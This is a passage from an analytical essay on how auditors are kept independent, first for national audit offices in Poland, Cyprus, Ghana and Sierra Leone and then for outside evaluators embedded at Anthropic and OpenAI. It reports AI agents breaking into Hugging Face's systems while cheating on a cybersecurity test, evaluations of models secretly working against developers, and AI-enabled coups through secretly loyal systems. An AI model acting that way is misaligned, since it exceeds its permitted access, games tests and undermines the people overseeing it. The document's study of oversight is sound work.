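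Wądołowska (2022), who interviewed Banaś for *The government wants to intimidate me but it won't work*, wrote that he had become one of the government's most powerful opponents. His office published a series of reports accusing ministers of breaking the law. In one, it concluded that officials had unlawfully tried to organise a postal election in 2020.

Since PiS couldn't fire him, the pressure came in other ways:

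- Banaś submitted 34 motions to appoint members of NIK's council between August 2019 and July 2022, but only seven candidates received positive opinions, according to NIK's *A shattering assessment report on system constraints on independence*. He later said that the incomplete council had paralysed NIK from September 2023.
- State-owned companies, including the oil company Orlen, disputed NIK's right to audit them, as reported in Notes from Poland's *Independence of Poland's state audit office threatened, finds international audit body* (2023).
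- Prosecutors, who answered to the justice minister, asked the Sejm to lift his immunity so that they could charge him over false asset declarations (Notes from Poland's *Polish state auditor reported to prosecutors for abuse of powers* (2022)).

NIK complained to the IDI, which investigated and published its *Assessment report on the allegations of systematic restrictions* (2023). According to a joint statement by European audit offices, published by the Netherlands Court of Audit (2023), the IDI concluded that the restrictions had affected the independence of NIK's head, the office's discretion and its access to information.

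The government denied all this. Elżbieta Witek, the speaker of the Sejm, said she couldn't see "any pressure whatsoever" and that the constitution forbade such pressure (TVN24's *Poland's chief auditor complains about government pressure on his institution*). Government politicians also called one of NIK's reports an act of political revenge.

The second defence had some merit. Banaś owed prosecutors an explanation whatever his audits had found, and his deputy had reported him for abuse of powers. In July 2023, less than three months before an election, he appeared at a press conference with Sławomir Mentzen, a leader of the far-right Confederation party. An auditor shouldn't try to decide who governs, but Notes from Poland also reported a recording in which Banaś said he would not let Confederation and PiS form a coalition.

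But leaving council seats empty was a bad remedy for a partisan auditor, because it obstructed everybody's audits, not just his disputes with PiS. After PiS lost its majority in the election, parliament filled the seats, and the European Commission recorded in 2024 that Poland had fully carried out its recommendation to do so. Banaś stayed until his term ended in 2025 (Banaś 2025, *Farewell message from NIK President Marian Banaś*). The rule against dismissal kept him in his post, but for several years his office couldn't operate normally.

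### A Cypriot auditor whom judges removed

Cyprus gives its auditor-general the same protection as its most senior judges. The president appoints him but can't dismiss him, and he has no fixed term. Only a panel of top judges can remove him, on the same grounds that apply to them. This looks stronger than the protection for the Comptroller General or the C&AG, because politicians don't vote on his removal.

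Odysseas Michaelides became auditor-general of Cyprus in 2014 and grew popular for his blunt reports, including those on the scheme under which Cyprus sold passports to rich foreigners. He argued in public for years with the attorney-general, George Savvides, and his deputy, Savvas Angelides, about their legal advice and their handling of particular cases. Savvides and Angelides had both been ministers in the government that ran the passport scheme.

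In 2024 Savvides asked the Supreme Constitutional Court to remove Michaelides for inappropriate conduct. The judges did so unanimously in September, and the president appointed a successor soon afterwards.

Everyone followed the removal rule, which let Savvides act against Michaelides even though Savvides was a party to the quarrel and Michaelides audited his department. The ground for removal was also broad. "Inappropriate conduct" could mean taking a bribe or being rude about powerful people, and an auditor can't always tell beforehand where judges will draw the line.

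Savvides argued the case was about Michaelides's behaviour, not his audits. The judges agreed that he had repeatedly overstepped his role and attacked other officials. The government said it respected an independent court's decision. Michaelides's supporters saw the case as punishment for his work.

This is the hardest of the four cases to judge. An unelected panel heard both sides, gave reasons and decided unanimously, which is close to what a designer would want. Michaelides founded a political party the following year, which made it easier for critics to say that he had been acting like a politician all along. But the case was brought by someone he audited, and a fair hearing doesn't remove that conflict of interest. A better rule would let only someone the auditor doesn't audit bring the case, and would require more specific grounds than inappropriate conduct.

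### Forced leave in Ghana

Ghana's constitution also protects the country's auditor-general like a senior judge. The president can remove him only if a formal inquiry finds misbehaviour, incompetence or incapacity. The constitution bars anyone from directing or controlling him in his work.

President John Mahama appointed Daniel Domelevo auditor-general of Ghana at the end of 2016, a few weeks after losing an election. Domelevo often used his power to order officials to repay misspent money. One order covered about $1 million that the new government had paid to Kroll, a British investigations company, and named Yaw Osafo-Maafo, the senior minister. The officials challenged the order in court.

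At the end of June 2020, President Nana Akufo-Addo told Domelevo to take 123 days of accumulated leave and hand over to his deputy. After Domelevo objected, the president's office increased the leave to 167 working days. Akufo-Addo never accused him of misconduct or started a removal inquiry. The leave kept Domelevo out of his post for eight months without any of the procedure the constitution required for removing him.

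The president's office relied on labour law, which entitles every worker to paid annual leave and doesn't let workers sign it away. The rule is good protection against employers, but it hardly explains why a president should force an auditor to take several years' worth of annual leave at once, during the auditor's dispute with a minister.

When Domelevo came back in March 2021, the chair of the board overseeing the audit service said his records showed he was already past the retirement age of 60. Domelevo disputed the date of birth in the records. The president told him to retire anyway, and he left.

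In May 2023 Ghana's Supreme Court ruled that the order to take leave had been unconstitutional. By then Domelevo had been out of office for more than two years, and the ruling didn't give him his job back. Mahama returned to power after the 2024 election and put Domelevo on a committee collecting allegations of corruption under Akufo-Addo. That appointment won't have persuaded Akufo-Addo's party that Domelevo was neutral, though it doesn't excuse the forced leave.

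### A three-year suspension in Sierra Leone

Sierra Leone's constitution has a similar rule. The president can remove the auditor-general only if a tribunal recommends it and two-thirds of parliament agrees. Lara Taylor-Pearce had held the post since 2011 and had criticised governments of both main parties.

In July 2021, the World Bank rated the independence of Sierra Leone's audit office as "moderate", the group for scores between 6 and 7.5 out of 10. Four months later, President Julius Maada Bio suspended the country's auditor general and one of her deputies, a few weeks before her office's yearly report was due. Her staff had been checking receipts from the president's foreign trips with the hotels that had supposedly issued them.

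The government said it was following the constitution. It had referred allegations of professional misconduct to a tribunal, and a suspension keeps the person under investigation from interfering with the inquiry. The allegations included breaching confidentiality by contacting outsiders about the president's travel. But auditors routinely ask third parties to confirm documents, especially if they suspect the auditee has forged them.

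The tribunal didn't report until 2024. It recommended removal, and parliament voted for it that December. The constitution required that vote, but Bio had already used the suspension to keep Taylor-Pearce out of her office for more than three years without one. Even if the tribunal had cleared her, she would have missed three years of audits.

The body that votes on removal should also have to approve any suspension, and the suspension should end automatically after a few months unless that body renews it. Ghana's case shows that these rules would also have to cover compulsory leave and anything else that keeps an auditor from working.

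### Warning signs

No single one of these signs proves that a government is trying to weaken its auditor, since most can have an innocent explanation. Such an explanation would be much less plausible if two or three appeared together.

- Senior posts below the auditor stay empty although she has proposed candidates, as at NIK. A vacancy at the top, like the GAO's in 2025-26, also matters if nobody with a part in filling it seems to be in a hurry.
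- Auditees that used to accept audits start to dispute the auditor's right to examine them. Poland's state-owned companies did this.
- The person who starts a case against the auditor is someone she audits or has publicly criticised, as in Cyprus. It is worth checking this even where the judges are independent.
- Officials discover an administrative problem with the auditor, such as unused leave or a wrong date of birth, just when she is in dispute with a minister. Ghana's government found both within nine months.
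- The government suspends the auditor shortly before a major report, with no date for a decision. In Sierra Leone the timing was suspicious from the first day, and the length of the suspension made it more so.
- The auditor starts to behave like a politician. Banaś's press conference with Mentzen gave people a good reason to doubt his reports, and it gave PiS a better excuse for obstructing them.

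## Who audits AI developers now

The constitutions of Ghana and Sierra Leone were meant to keep their national auditors in office, but most outsiders who examine AI developers have only an agreement with the company. In late 2026, the leading developers chose their own evaluators and decided how much to show them, though one evaluator had already used its access to contradict a developer publicly.

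### The pledges of September 2026

AI companies had used outside evaluators for years, mostly to test what a model could do and to find safety problems the company had missed. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI let in two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from another nonprofit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days on site at first and six in the end. There was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

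On 12 September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, proposed a more permanent arrangement in which each leading developer would give a team of outsiders ongoing, "employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to do the same.

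Amodei compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. This seems right, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisor and the supervisor's agency can punish the bank.

### METR inside Anthropic

By mid-October, six METR employees had office space and equipment at Anthropic, and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute a redaction publicly, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed (CNA's *Anthropic grants outside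 evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*).

Most of Anthropic's other evaluators get less. The company has three tiers of access:

1. Evaluators carry out a narrow investigation and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier.
2. Evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
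3. Evaluators have employee-like access and similar publication rights to the second tier. METR is in this one.

METR had already started a separate project at Anthropic, which gives some idea of how redactions work in practice. For about 11 weeks from mid-August, it studied internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that help from AI explained much of the increase.

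METR also reviewed part of the risk report that Anthropic had published in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also said the public report understated how much development was accelerating. METR was evidently willing to publish awkward findings even while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

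But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

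His argument is reasonable, but it lets the company decide which evidence about itself is too dangerous to publish. METR reduced this problem by listing the kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't judge whether it supports METR's conclusions.

Gyges also doubts METR's independence and thinks it has too few staff. METR says that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its disagreement with Anthropic. That publication counts somewhat against the worry that METR would be lenient, but six people are still very few to examine a whole company.

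### Who pays Anthropic's evaluators?

METR is funded by donations and takes no fee for its evaluations. It does accept model access and free usage from AI companies, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Anthropic therefore has no fee to cut, but it could hinder METR's work by withdrawing access or free usage.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

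Under Anthropic's own criteria in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may well meet this test because it is so large, but it still has a reason to avoid embarrassing a business partner.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has four assessors:

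- Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for bad behaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.
- Transluce, another nonprofit, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.
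- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI to monitor and debug training runs.

Goodfire's part looks more like consulting than auditing, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the idea down, which suggests that it values its independence. But an auditor has much more at stake than next year's fee if the auditee might buy it.

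Transluce published the terms of its pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace, but does not otherwise pay Transluce. OpenAI approves each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It also decides on every request for more access. Transluce will report what access it asked for, what it got and how any refusals affected its conclusions.

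Transluce controls what its report concludes, but OpenAI sees the report first and can request redactions. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were internal. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, and Transluce can complain to it about access or redactions.

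Within OpenAI's arrangement, the committee comes closest to a Public Accounts Committee, because it gets the full report and doesn't work for the managers being examined. But it belongs to the board of a foundation tied to OpenAI, and nobody has promised that it will question those managers in public.

Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This resembles the NAO's practice of agreeing facts with a department before publication. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency". OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

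These terms fall well short of what Altman promised in September, and Transluce says its access isn't "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it and whom OpenAI hasn't approved, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with bad news about OpenAI is unlikely to come forward under that rule.

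OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. It may do so. Transluce and OpenAI have agreed to aim for a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, though OpenAI will still decide how much broader that access is.

### Internal auditors and government testers

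An internal auditor is an employee who checks whether the company follows its own rules. In a well-run company, she reports to both the board and management, and the board must approve her dismissal. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to make someone, such as a head of internal audit, responsible for assuring the board that the company is managing severe risks properly. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to meet that code.

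Internal auditors can probably see more than any outsider and know where to look, but they are also the easiest to remove. OpenAI recently fired three employees who worked on safety, including Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for two of the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. None of the three was an auditor, and the firings don't prove that OpenAI was punishing criticism. But an employee who checks her own company's safety work can hardly ignore that possibility.

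Government institutes also test AI models, and developers neither pay nor choose them. In 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes, which have both since changed their names, jointly tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They found that users could trick it into giving answers it should have refused, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. The American institute was working under voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer could decline to take part, and neither institute had the power to stop a release.

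### Who controls each auditor

| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who can end the work | Who sees the report | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The developer | The developer | The developer, ideally with the board's approval | Managers and the board | Managers or the board decide |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, with METR's agreement | METR's donors; Anthropic provides access, equipment and space | Anthropic or METR | The public, with redactions | METR can publish; Anthropic decides what to change |
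| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Presumably Anthropic, as the client | Anthropic; fewer rights to publish than METR | Anthropic decides |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each team member | Transluce pays its staff; OpenAI covers computing | It ends after six weeks; a follow-up needs OpenAI's agreement | The safety committee in full; the public with redactions | Transluce can publish; OpenAI decides what to change |
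| Government institutes, as in 2024 | The government | The government | Either side, since the agreements are voluntary | The public gets a summary | The developer decides |

Compared with the GAO and the NAO, government testers are strongest on appointment and funding, because the developer controls neither, but they lack a legal right to records. METR has its own funding, deep access and a right to publish that Anthropic has accepted, but nothing protects its place inside the company. Transluce also has its own funding, but it has much less access and a few weeks to use it.

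Accenture seems to be the least protected of the outside evaluators, since Anthropic both picks and pays it. Internal auditors depend on the developer for their whole salary, and any protection they have comes from the board.

None of the outside evaluators has a fixed term or a removal rule like the Comptroller General's. These arrangements also have no equivalent of the American law that requires agency heads to tell Congress what they have done about the GAO's recommendations. McCandlish was acting voluntarily when he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis and take new safety measures.

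Action against a developer has to come from elsewhere. California sued OpenAI the same week the company announced its assessors. The state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### The White House accord and the bills

On 29 September 2026, six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Anthropic describes it as a pledge to "partner with" outside auditors or evaluators, so each company apparently chooses its own.

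OpenAI says its four assessments support its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz thinks this is plausibly true, but notes that the announcement didn't mention Altman's stronger promise of employee-like access. The accord's commitments are so loose that a company can meet them by hiring almost any credible evaluator for almost any job.

A law could stop a developer from refusing an audit. Illinois's SB 315 calls for independent audits every year from 2028, so a developer couldn't respond to a harsh report by giving up audits. But if the developer still picks the auditor, it can hire a more lenient one the next year, as Gujarat's factories could.

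California's SB 813, as drafted in early 2025, would have the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers. A certified developer would gain a defence in some lawsuits over harm that its AI caused. Federal drafts would also license private verifiers. Licensing gives the government some power over verifiers, since they could lose their licences for careless work. But the defence in court makes a certificate valuable, so developers would have a strong reason to seek the verifier that grants one most easily.

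Another California bill, AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would take reports of misconduct by them. This would help the public find out about bad auditors, but somebody would have to notice the misconduct first. In a confidential audit, that would usually be the developer or one of the auditor's own staff, and a developer has no reason to complain about an audit that was too lenient.

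### A plan for private auditors

The fullest plan for improving on all this comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. A frontier AI audit, as they define it, is a third party's examination of a leading developer's safety and security claims and practices, using non-public information. It would cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
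- unintended behaviour by the AI
- theft of models or data
- social harms, such as addiction to AI

For each one, the auditor would check the company's claims and compare what it does with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The auditor would examine the whole organisation, not just the models it sells, because a model can do harm before its release, as happened in the attack on Hugging Face six months later.

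Audits differ in how much a reader can rely on them, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

- At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about a particular system. This was the best that anyone did when the paper appeared. The paper recommends it as a starting point for all frontier AI.
- At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the company. This is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
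- At AAL-3, the auditor takes still less on trust. Nobody can yet do this, for technical and organisational reasons.
- At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. This isn't feasible yet either.

By this scale, Transluce's pilot looks like AAL-1, since it covers selected tests and OpenAI controls the access. METR's work inside Anthropic seems closer to AAL-2. A company determined to deceive its auditor might succeed at either level. A reader of a clean report from METR or Transluce is therefore still trusting the developer to some extent, however honest the evaluators are.

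Brundage and colleagues also want each audit finding to list its assumptions and to lapse when one of them stops being true. Developers change their systems so often that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks. Auditors would combine periodic deep reviews with automated monitoring, and would review again after a major release or a serious incident. Without similar monitoring and follow-up reviews, an annual audit like the one in the Illinois bill would be out of date for much of the year.

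To keep auditors independent, the plan has four main rules:

- Auditors must disclose their financial relationships with developers.
- Standard terms of engagement stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. OpenAI's four assessors, by contrast, each have different terms.
- People moving between a developer and an audit firm, in either direction, must wait for a cooling-off period.
- The industry should urgently look for ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

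The cooling-off rule goes further than the British one in one respect. A former C&AG has to wait before taking certain jobs, but the 2011 Act doesn't stop a civil servant from becoming C&AG and auditing his old department. Disclosure is the weakest of the four. Readers may discount a report if they know its author owns shares in the developer, but they can't tell how much to discount it, so Anthropic's rule against equity is better than disclosure alone.

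AI auditors also need oversight, and Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The PCAOB inspects the firms that audit listed companies and can punish those firms. The AI nonprofit would write standards for the government to approve, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

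Such inspections would make a lenient audit riskier for the auditor, much as back-checks did in Gujarat. But listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors under the PCAOB, so this model would not remove the conflict of interest. It would work only if the inspectors could see the evidence behind an audit, including whatever the developer had redacted from the public report.

People from METR, Apollo and Transluce are among the paper's many authors, and those organisations could get more work if developers adopted the plan. But the paper also proposes a body that could put such organisations out of business, so self-interest doesn't explain the whole plan.

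### Lenient private auditors or slow public ones?

Critics of private auditing say auditors will go easy on firms that pay them, as auditors in Gujarat did when factories chose and paid them. An AI auditor may have even more reason to be lenient, because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and an auditor who upset two of them would lose a large part of the market.

The usual objection to government audits of AI developers is that governments lack the staff, skills or speed. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly for this reason. Speed is probably their strongest argument. An agency can take 30 days just to comment on a draft GAO report, and by then a developer may have changed the system the auditors examined.

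The argument about staff and skill is less convincing, because private evaluators are short of people too. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to leave much of their analysis to AI agents. Governments can also hire people with some of the necessary skills. The American and British institutes were testing models for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities in 2024, although that was a much narrower job than auditing a company.

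Refusing the developer's money isn't enough either. METR and Transluce take no fees, but they need the developer's permission to enter the building. A threat to withdraw that permission could work much like the threats to the GAO's budget that David Walker took into account in 2003. A developer that wants a friendlier evaluator can let a six-week pilot end and invite somebody else, without having to fire anyone.

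## Designing an outside auditor for an AGI developer

If an AI developer shouldn't be able to dismiss its auditor, someone else has to control the auditor's appointment, budget and access. The choice of who should do this depends on who else would prefer a lenient audit, which differs between a private company with rivals, a company that depends on government contracts, and a single dominant project that the state runs or helps to run.

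### A private developer among rivals

An AGI developer's auditor mostly needs protection from the developer. She also needs some protection from the rest of the industry, because the few companies that could hire her next all prefer light audits. The government has no direct stake in the findings, although it may want a domestic developer to beat foreign ones.

A regulator is probably the best outside body in this case. It can assign auditors, collect fees from every developer and punish a company that refuses access. The usual danger is that the industry gradually captures it. A paper that Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology co-wrote in September 2026 warns of capture and of "regulatory moats", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). A moat here is a rule that large companies can afford to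 follow but new competitors can't.

A legislature would be clumsy at running audits, but it could receive the reports and question the company's managers in public, as the Public Accounts Committee questions civil servants. It can be fairly impartial about a private company because no political party's record is at stake, though companies can still try to influence legislators through campaign donations.

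An independent trust, a legal body whose trustees must spend its money on a stated purpose, could choose and pay auditors without a new law. It would have no power over a developer that hadn't signed up, but a contract could make a developer's exit slow and public, for example by requiring two years' notice. A trust might therefore be a useful stopgap.

A group of states has more leverage, because a developer wants to sell in all of them. They could make a shared audit a condition of market access. The states would probably take years to agree on the terms, so this option makes most sense if the developer's home government is shielding it.

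Whichever body is in charge has to decide who does the work. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing systems, mostly American, in fields such as aviation, nuclear cybersecurity, medical software and company accounts. They distinguish four kinds of auditor:

- A public body faces public scrutiny and can have legal powers and security clearances, but it is slow to hire and to change.
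- A private auditor whom a public body appoints has a reason to do good work, because she wants the next appointment. She may have rare skills, but the tendering process is slow.
- An auditor whom the developer selects is more flexible and has similar skills, but she has a reason to be lenient.
- An internal auditor knows the product and can see everything, but she shares the company's interests.

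Public bodies did more of the auditing in industries where failures could badly hurt outsiders, risks were uncertain, evidence was sensitive and expensive to check, and a few companies dominated the market. In aviation, public bodies take part at every stage of the audit. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only checks the auditors.

Stein and colleagues want public bodies directly involved in tests that need access to an AI model's inner workings or could reveal how to misuse it, for instance to build a biological weapon. Private auditors under public supervision could run standard benchmark tests and do most audits of a company's governance and security.

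This division of labour is sensible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Stein and colleagues recorded who audits each industry, but not whether the audits work. They assume an arrangement is effective if it suits its industry's risks.

They also estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction like the US would need hundreds of auditors, because a single threat could occupy up to a dozen. Many would have to be technical specialists, who make up more than 70 percent of the auditing teams at the US Food and Drug Administration. They assumed an AI industry worth $25 billion a year, the American figure for 2024, so the estimate is probably too low now.

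The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would make some outside scrutiny of AI developers compulsory. It proposes audits and transparency reports for the leading developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill would also embed outside evaluators in the developers' offices and that OpenAI supports it. In late November 2026, the outlet still listed who would license and pay AI auditors among the questions to watch. Whether the evaluators are more independent than the ones OpenAI already has will depend largely on who licenses and pays them.

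### A developer that depends on government contracts

If the government is the developer's main customer, the auditor needs protection from both. An agency that has promised to deliver a system by a certain date may be as reluctant as the company to hear about its flaws. The agency can also influence what the company tells an auditor, because it decides whether to renew the contract. Executive Order 14438 also requires federal contractors to tell the White House about congressional requests, which gives the government early warning.

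A regulator inside the same government is less dependable here. Two bills introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026 would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence led by a secretary, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. That secretary would serve in the cabinet with a defence secretary whose department might be the developer's biggest customer, and the president could fire either.

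A legislature is probably the better choice, since the audit now partly concerns how the executive spends public money. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that the GAO and the inspectors general could audit the AI that federal agencies use, because an agency's own auditors may miss the same problems as the teams they review. Such audits would cover how the agency uses a system but reveal much less about how the company trained it.

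A contract can fill this gap. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require frontier AI audits when they buy AI, with stricter requirements for fields such as defence and health. Congress would do better to put the requirement in a statute, because an agency in a hurry could leave it out of a contract.

The government can also depend on the developer. If the armed forces rely on one company's model, then after an unfavorable audit the government must choose between a risky system and none at all. Officials who face that choice have a strong reason not to commission the audit, so someone else should decide whether to audit. Allied governments that buy the same system could help by insisting on audits of their own.

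### A single state-backed project

At first sight, a state project suits a legislative auditor best, because the auditee belongs to the executive or works closely with it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that in 2021 the GAO examined Operation Warp Speed, the American government's programme with private companies to develop Covid-19 vaccines.

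But a legislature protects its auditor by voting, and a government with a majority can win most votes. It can legally cut her budget, approve a friendly successor and decline to pursue records that the project withholds. The auditor would formally answer to an outside body, but the same people would control both that body and the project.

Parties normally have some reason to want an honest auditor because they expect to be in opposition one day. An AGI project could weaken that incentive. It might do something irreversible between two elections, before a new majority could stop it. The people in charge might also use the project to stay in power.

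Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine that danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They argue that coups have needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that advanced AI could replace those people. A project's leader might openly make its AI systems loyal to himself, or someone might give them a loyalty that nobody else could detect. A governing party that doesn't expect to lose power has no reason to keep a strong auditor.

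A legislature's usefulness to an outside auditor can change quickly. In late 2026, the president's party controlled both houses of Congress, but from January Democrats would have at least 259 House seats to 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. If the White House had been running an AGI project, Congress would probably have been a poor outside body for the project's auditor in December and a good one in January.

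Even the new majority would struggle to create an auditor the president didn't want. The Democrats would be 31 votes short of overriding a veto in the House and 11 short in the Senate. Wiblin also discusses this obstacle in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. The Democrats could refuse to fund the project until the president accepted an auditor, but this would work only if the project needed money from Congress. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a president might centralise AGI development under the Defense Production Act, which lets him compel companies to accept defence contracts and control the supply of materials. Whether he could do this without Congress is disputed.

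Setting up the auditor would be much easier before the project exists, when neither party knows which of them will run the project.

The alternatives to a legislature also have serious problems. A regulator would belong to the same executive as the project, and a trust can't compel a state to do anything. Foreign governments have strong reasons to worry about the project, but the project can refuse to let their inspectors in unless it needs something from those governments, such as chips.

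Hastings-Woodhouse proposes research into ways of checking compliance with an international agreement on AI. Some of these methods, such as monitoring electricity use to detect an undeclared training run, might not require anyone to enter the project. Other governments could use them to learn that a large model was in training, but not whether it was safe or whom it obeyed.

| | Private developer among rivals | Developer dependent on government contracts | Single state-backed project |
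|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor needs protection from | The developer and the rest of the industry | The developer and the government that buys from it | The project's leaders, the government and its majority in the legislature |
| Legislature | Good at questioning managers, clumsy at running audits | Probably the best choice | Weak unless its decisions need opposition votes |
| Regulator | Probably the best choice | Works for the same government as the customer | Works for the same government as the project |
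| Independent trust | A stopgap, if developers sign up | Could cover unclassified work | Has no power over the state |
| Group of states | Slow, but useful if the home government shields the developer | Allied customers could insist on their own audits | Could act as outside witnesses, if they can get evidence |

For a state project, the least bad choice is probably a committee of the legislature that can't act without opposition votes. Stein and colleagues are less helpful here because they assume private developers and civilian audits. They rate public bodies as the most independent auditors partly because the public can scrutinise them, but a secret project largely escapes that scrutiny.

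### Proposals for overseeing a state project

Hastings-Woodhouse's report makes unusually detailed proposals for making a centralised US AGI project safer, though it takes no position on whether the US should centralise AGI development. She thinks the GAO and the inspectors general would be a useful foundation but probably lack technical expertise. She therefore suggests a Special Inspector General for the project, like the ones Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the 2008 bank rescue. A separate team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe before each new stage.

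She would also create a civilian board of technical experts, with authority from Congress to allow or forbid the project's most important steps. The project would have to stop at set points, including before training a model, before using it internally and before giving it access to more systems. It could continue only if a supermajority of the board accepted its evidence that the next step was safe.

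This board would be far more powerful than a legislative auditor, because a deadlock would stop the project. But Hastings-Woodhouse was writing before *Trump v. Slaughter*. A board that can forbid a training run probably exercises executive power, in which case the president could dismiss its members. The president could also fire a Special Inspector General, as President Trump has already done with other inspectors general.

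The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, one of her models, fits an auditor better. It oversees the Energy Department's nuclear weapons facilities. The president nominates its members, up to five, and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may belong to one party. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified candidates. The department must let the board into its facilities and respond to its recommendations, but it can reject them. Congress could give an auditor of AI developers the same rights to enter facilities and receive responses, and place the auditor in the legislative branch.

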